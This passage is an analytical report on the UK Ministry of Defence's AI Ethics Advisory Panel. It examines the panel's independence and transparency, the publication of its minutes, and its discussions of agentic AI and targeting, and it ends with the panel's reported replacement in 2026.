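In its defence, the government twice pointed to the panel's character, calling it an "independent expert panel" and saying that its experts included "critical perspectives". The second description is accurate. The ministry kept Moyes on the panel even though his organisation, Article 36, had publicly criticised the policy. Article 36's *New UK government position on autonomous weapons* objected that "context appropriate human involvement" could mean almost anything, and that the military was in effect telling the public to "leave it to us".

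The word "independent" is harder to defend. In the Ministry of Defence membership list of January 2024, six of the fifteen members are officials or serving officers, up from five of fifteen in June 2022. One of the six is the chair, Lincoln, who was also responsible for carrying out the AI strategy and chaired a separate AI Delivery Group that the ministry had set up to drive it forward. He therefore led both the people who were introducing AI and the panel that was supposed to challenge them. There is a practical case for this, since advice that goes straight to the responsible official is less likely to get lost, but it does not make the panel independent of him.

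Many of the members were probably independent in another sense, because they did not work for the ministry and could disagree with it. They seem to have valued this. In July 2022, after the policy was published, the panel discussed what it should become, and most members preferred to remain a "community of expertise" because they thought this protected their independence and allowed open discussion.

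The Ministry of Defence minutes of that meeting record a further reason, which was that members would have to declare their interests in companies they were associated with if the panel took on more formal policy-making powers. Yet the terms of reference already required members to declare conflicts of interest. Either those present had forgotten the rule or nobody was applying it strictly. The response could fairly have described the panel as "a ministry panel with independent members", but readers would then have asked who those members worked for.

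### Six meetings or seven

The government wrote that the panel "has now met six times", most recently in September 2023. The panel had already met a seventh time on 25 January, almost four weeks before the response came out.

This looks like a drafting slip. The text was already in clearance when the seventh meeting took place, and probably nobody updated the number. Concealment is unlikely, because the ministry's membership list refers to "the latest panel meeting in January 2024". The slip still mattered a little, because the government promised the minutes of "the previous 6" meetings. Taken literally, that promise excluded the seventh, at which members discussed the Lords report and their own future.

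### The reception

Drone Wars UK thought the response contained little new. In *Proceed in Harmony*, the group argued that the government had welcomed recommendations that suited its plans and rejected those that challenged them, above all the call to define autonomous weapon systems. The group called the response "a public relations document" and said the ministry listened to experts who largely agreed with it and would politely ignore anyone else.

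The group did not discuss the paragraphs on the panel, and its verdict only partly fits them. The promise to publish the minutes was not new in February, since the ministry had raised the idea in the autumn. But publishing them did not obviously suit the ministry, which had refused to do so the summer before, and Drone Wars UK had itself campaigned for it. Moyes's seat on the panel is also evidence against the claim that the ministry listened only to its supporters, though it does not prove that he had influence.

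Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, complained in Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting ‘responsibly’ on military AI* that "responsible AI" had become a substitute for harder ethical questions, especially about targeting. A person who quickly approves a machine's targets with little scrutiny is technically involved but does not exercise meaningful control. A panel with a working brief on weapons might have examined this sort of problem.

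The Lords debated the report on 19 April 2024. According to Hansard (2024), Lisvane gave the government "two cheers". One of the six points he welcomed was the review of the panel's role, including its transparency, which he called key to keeping public confidence. Lord Mitchell described the reply as "tepid and, on occasion, wrong", but he was talking mostly about procurement and his own proposal for keeping the report up to date. Browne argued for a definition of autonomous weapons. Lisvane was the only peer to mention the panel before the minister's closing speech.

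The minister, the Earl of Minto, went slightly further than the written response. He said the ministry accepted the recommendation to make the panel's advice more transparent and had "just published" the minutes of all six previous meetings, with the membership and terms of reference. He was repeating the wrong count, as the panel had held its seventh meeting nearly three months earlier. He also called the panel independent.

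Minto said the ministry was looking at ways for the panel to include more external experts' views on sensitive cases. This was more specific than February's "independent expert function" because it linked the experts to the existing panel. He did not mention a transparency report or Recommendation 33, and no peer had asked him when the panel would take up autonomous weapons.

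## What changed after the government's reply

The ministry published the panel's first minutes about two months after the government's response, and later those of every meeting up to December 2025. It did much less about the panel's remit and independence. According to Drone Wars UK, the ministry replaced the panel in 2026.

### What the ministry published

The first minutes seem to have gone online on 19 April 2024, the day of the Lords debate. Each document on the government's file server has an identifier that appears to encode its upload time, and the identifiers of the first batch match that date. The Earl of Minto also said in the debate that the ministry had "just published" the minutes. Peers therefore had little or no chance to read them before speaking.

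The Ministry of Defence published the minutes of the September 2023 and January 2024 meetings, although the government's written promise had left out the January meeting. These minutes were the main new material, because Drone Wars UK had put the records of the first five meetings online eight months earlier. The ministry also published a membership list and its terms of reference. These were still the terms of April 2020, under which officials were not supposed to publish minutes.

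The identifiers of the later files roughly show how long readers had to wait, although the ministry may have published some a little after uploading them.

| Meeting | Minutes uploaded | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2021 | 19 April 2024 | More than three years |
| 15 September 2023 | 19 April 2024 | Seven months |
| 25 January 2024 | 19 April 2024 | Twelve weeks |
| 24 May 2024 | 16 December 2024 | Nearly seven months |
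| 26 September 2024 | 16 December 2024 | Under twelve weeks |
| 19 February 2025 | 28 March 2025 | Five weeks |
| 3 December 2025 | 30 March 2026 | Nearly four months |

Paul Lincoln told the September 2024 meeting that the ministry had published previous minutes and would continue to do so "as a matter of routine". According to these dates, the minutes of the May meeting did not appear until almost three months later. The ministry never seems to have set a deadline, but it eventually published minutes for every meeting. It numbered the December 2025 meeting as the eleventh, and there are eleven sets of minutes.

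The committee had also asked for agendas and an annual transparency report. The Ministry of Defence web page for the panel has its terms of reference, membership and minutes, but does not mention agendas or an annual report. The missing agendas matter less than the missing report, since the headings in the minutes give much the same information, only later. An annual report is not discussed in the minutes of any meeting after January 2024.

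The ministry did create another channel for reporting on AI ethics. By September 2024 it had appointed 18 Responsible AI Senior Officers, one for each defence organisation, to make sure its policy was followed. Their assurance statements are about how the ministry develops and uses AI. Parliament could learn a good deal from them that is not in the panel's minutes, but they would not replace a report on what the panel advised and what officials did about it. In February 2025 an official said the ministry intended to present an analysis of the statements to the panel at its next meeting, but the minutes of that meeting contain no such item.

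Members' interests remained the weakest part of the record. In May 2024, four years after the Ministry of Defence committed to publishing members' declarations, its minutes ended with a plan to contact members and compile their conflicts of interest. The subject does not appear in the later minutes.

A case arose at the next meeting, when panel member David Whetham presented an AI ethics training tool that his team at King's College London was building under contract to Dstl. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024) for September explain that the team had won the contract in a competition, so nobody hid the connection. But the panel was discussing the merits of a product that one of its members was selling to the ministry, and there is no sign that anyone treated this as a conflict of interest.

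### From principles to procedures

In 2024 the panel spent most of its time on how the ministry's staff should apply the five ethical principles. Chris Moore-Bick told the May meeting that the ministry had issued Dependable AI (JSP 936), the rulebook Lincoln had described to the Lords. For the moment, only people inside the ministry could read it. Officials said they wanted advice on how to put it into practice, not comments on its text, and had invited two of the organisations that were furthest ahead.

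The first was the Army, which was setting up an AI centre to keep track of its AI projects and their risks. The second was the Submarine Delivery Agency, which buys and maintains the Navy's submarines. Its presenters repeated the government's commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons at all times, however the forces used AI. They also explained how checks on AI would have to fit into the agency's existing safety procedures. The subject was the agency's governance, and the minutes do not describe any particular AI system on a submarine.

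The panel's hardest question that day was about urgent capability requirements, the ministry's fast-track process for buying equipment. Officials expected some of these purchases to involve AI eventually, and asked how to adapt the process without slowing operations or letting unethical systems through.

The minutes record two answers that are hard to reconcile. One was that a rushed purchase leaves less time for testing, which makes a system's behaviour harder to predict, and that the ministry might have to compensate with systems that are easier to explain. The other was that it would be "questionable" to give up robustness and reliability for speed. The second answer seems safer, because an operator may understand why a system chose a target and still be using it in conditions that nobody tested. The panel did not settle the matter, and the minutes do not show what officials changed as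 a result.

Attendees also wanted suppliers to build in a "dial" that let users set the degree of human involvement. They wanted future toolkits to include guidance on the legal reviews that the UK must carry out on new weapons.

In September, a Dstl specialist presented a toolkit for assessing ethical risk. JSP 936 required every team using or developing AI to assess this risk. A team first answers five questions about the benefits of its system, the ethical risks and ways to reduce them. If any risk scores medium or higher, the team must consult experts and the people affected. High and very high risks need approval from someone more senior. The team also logs the risks and what it has done about them.

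Members asked who would keep the log up to date and where the ministry would find enough experts. Members had warned in May against turning risk assessment into a tick-box exercise, and they gave a similar warning about Whetham's training cards. The minutes' description of the toolkit does not mention weapons reviews, so it is unclear whether officials took up that suggestion.

This work was useful, probably more so than further argument about the wording of the principles. It continued the panel's move towards practice, which had begun with the 2023 workshops. But the panel was reviewing procedures that other people would later apply to weapons, and it did not check whether those people applied them properly.

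At the end of the September meeting, Peter Lee suggested a future agenda item on public perceptions of autonomous weapon systems and human dignity. The item does not appear in the minutes of the next two meetings.

### Agentic AI and targeting

The February 2025 meeting was about agentic AI, which pursues goals by taking actions with some independence, whereas a chatbot mainly responds to what its user types. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) summarise three presentations. In one, Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, described how developers were turning language models into agents that could read email or book holidays. In another, Steven Meers of Dstl identified possible military uses in command and control, logistics and office work, and warned about invented answers, loss of human skills and enemies exploiting weaknesses in the software.

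Nick Colosimo of BAE Systems concentrated on swarms, which are groups of machines that coordinate. He argued that unlimited agency creates unlimited risk, so engineers have to limit it. They can let operators set formal bounds on what a system may do, check its behaviour while it runs, and add safeguards that do not depend on the AI. A self-driving car, for example, can carry radar and other sensors in addition to its main system. He thought engineers could adapt existing methods to physical swarms, but that this might be harder for agents in cyberspace.

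The discussion also raised problems that engineering alone would not solve. People are bad at stating exactly what they want, and an agent with a vague goal can more easily do something its user never intended. Each additional agent is another possible point of failure. Operators would need training in how to disagree with a machine, and existing tests did not adequately measure how humans and AI performed together.

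These ideas are relevant to autonomous weapons, and those present suggested that the UN expert group on such weapons could develop them further. Lincoln had also asked whether agentic AI meant that the ministry should set new permissions in its policy, but the minutes contain no answer.

The panel first took up targeting on 3 December 2025, just over two years after the Lords committee had asked the government to widen the panel's remit "immediately". The guest speaker was Alexander Blanchard, a witness to the committee in 2023 and by then at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. He presented a paper comparing autonomous weapons with AI decision support systems. Decision support systems sort information and may suggest a target, but leave the decision to attack to a person.

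According to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) for December, Blanchard told the panel that such a system can mistake a civilian for a combatant, but that the mistake causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. He therefore wanted the ministry to focus on whether users could challenge, correct or ignore the system's output.

Another concern in the discussion was that looking at systems one at a time hides a slow change in the human role. If the forces hand legal checks and ethical reviews to software too, people may end up fitting their judgement around what the machine requires. A further concern was that AI used well before a targeting decision can influence it without anyone noticing. An analyst might rely on one system to sort reports and another to summarise them, and the commander who approves the strike may know about neither. Attendees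 suggested that the forces should record which AI systems had contributed to a decision and who had checked them.

This is the best discussion of weapons in the published minutes, and it shows what the panel could contribute when asked to discuss them. But the panel was discussing an academic paper. None of the minutes from May 2024 to December 2025 describe a review of a live weapon programme or of anything the forces did in an armed conflict.

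Drone Wars UK has listed 26 important ministry programmes that develop AI for warfighting. They include Project Asgard, which is meant to give the Army an AI-enabled strike capability, and the Digital Targeting Web, which would connect sensors to weapons across the forces. General Sir Richard Barrons, who co-wrote the government's 2025 Strategic Defence Review, told the Commons Defence Committee in July 2026 that the web would help to rank targets and allocate them to weapons, "supervised by clever people". Blanchard had asked the panel whether the people supervising such a system could realistically disagree with it. Neither Project Asgard nor the Digital Targeting Web appears in the minutes of the four meetings.

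Nothing in the minutes suggests that the panel discussed secret programmes, though it may have done so and left them out of the record. The government had said in 2024 that it was still working out how outside experts could look at sensitive cases, and the minutes do not mention any result of that work.

### The chair and the long gap

Lincoln chaired the meetings of September 2024 and February 2025. He presumably also chaired the May 2024 meeting, since the minutes record the Second Permanent Secretary welcoming members, though they do not list him as present. After the February 2025 meeting, the panel did not meet for more than nine months.

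In the meantime, the government published the Strategic Defence Review, which called for much greater use of AI, and the ministry reorganised itself under a programme called Defence Reform. When members finally met in December, one of their comments was that the review had missed an opportunity, because it did not sufficiently recognise the ministry's responsibility for shaping the law and norms on military AI. In 2022, too, they had commented on the autonomous weapons policy after it was published.

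Tim Dafforn, the ministry's Chief Scientific Adviser, chaired the December meeting in place of the Director General for Transformation. The panel was almost five years old, but Moore-Bick told members that the ministry had yet to confirm who would chair it in future. The minutes do not mention anyone from outside the ministry as a possible chair.

The outside membership had hardly changed. All six outside members who attended in December had also been at the first meeting in March 2021, and the only new outsiders named in the minutes since May 2024 were guest speakers. After such long service, members knew the ministry's policy well, but this also meant that the people testing the policy in 2025 were largely those who had helped write its principles in 2021.

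Members wanted more to do, and told Dafforn that the ministry should hold such meetings more often if it wanted to engage credibly with these issues. The terms of reference allowed up to four formal meetings a year, and in 2025 the ministry had held two. Dafforn asked the secretariat to plan a regular series of meetings.

The ministry still wanted advice. At the December meeting, Moore-Bick had shared early thoughts on updating the 2022 policy to reflect advances in AI and the Strategic Defence Review. Members suggested that the new version cover agentic AI and cyber security, define terms such as "AI assurance", and consider the ethical risks of not using AI as well as of using it. They also wanted it to present ethics as an "enabler" that lets people make decisions confidently within clear limits. That is a reasonable way to win over a military audience, provided the limits sometimes stop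 a project. Moore-Bick invited further comments after the meeting.

### The reported replacement in 2026

The campaign group Drone Wars UK reported in autumn 2026 that the ministry had replaced the panel with an AI Expert Advisory Group, and added: "Experts apparently being preferred to ethics." This took up two sentences of a long post about an American missile strike on a school in Iran. The group did not say when or why the ministry had replaced the panel, who belonged to the new body, what it could advise on or whether it would publish minutes.

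In August 2026, the ministry's web page for the panel still described it as "central to ongoing efforts" to apply the ethical principles. This is weak evidence against the report, because the page also named the Second Permanent Secretary as chair, which the December minutes show was already out of date. The ministry may have made the change after August, or it may not have updated the page.

Drone Wars UK had reason to be suspicious. It mentioned the news alongside a new £100 million taskforce for adopting AI faster, which ministers had exempted from standard financial and procedural controls. It also cited a Financial Times headline from that summer, according to which the British military was considering lethal strikes without human approval. If the headline was accurate, the ministry was weighing the kind of decision on which the Lords committee had wanted the panel's advice.

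Still, it is hard to tell from a group's name what it does. The old panel had "ethics" in its title but spent most of its time away from weapons, and a group of AI experts could include ethicists and see real programmes. The replacement could also be a by-product of Defence Reform, which had already left the panel without a settled chair. The change would be easier to judge if the ministry published the new group's terms of reference and membership, as it eventually did for the panel. Lincoln's promise to publish minutes routinely applied to the panel, so the ministry would have to make it again for the new group.
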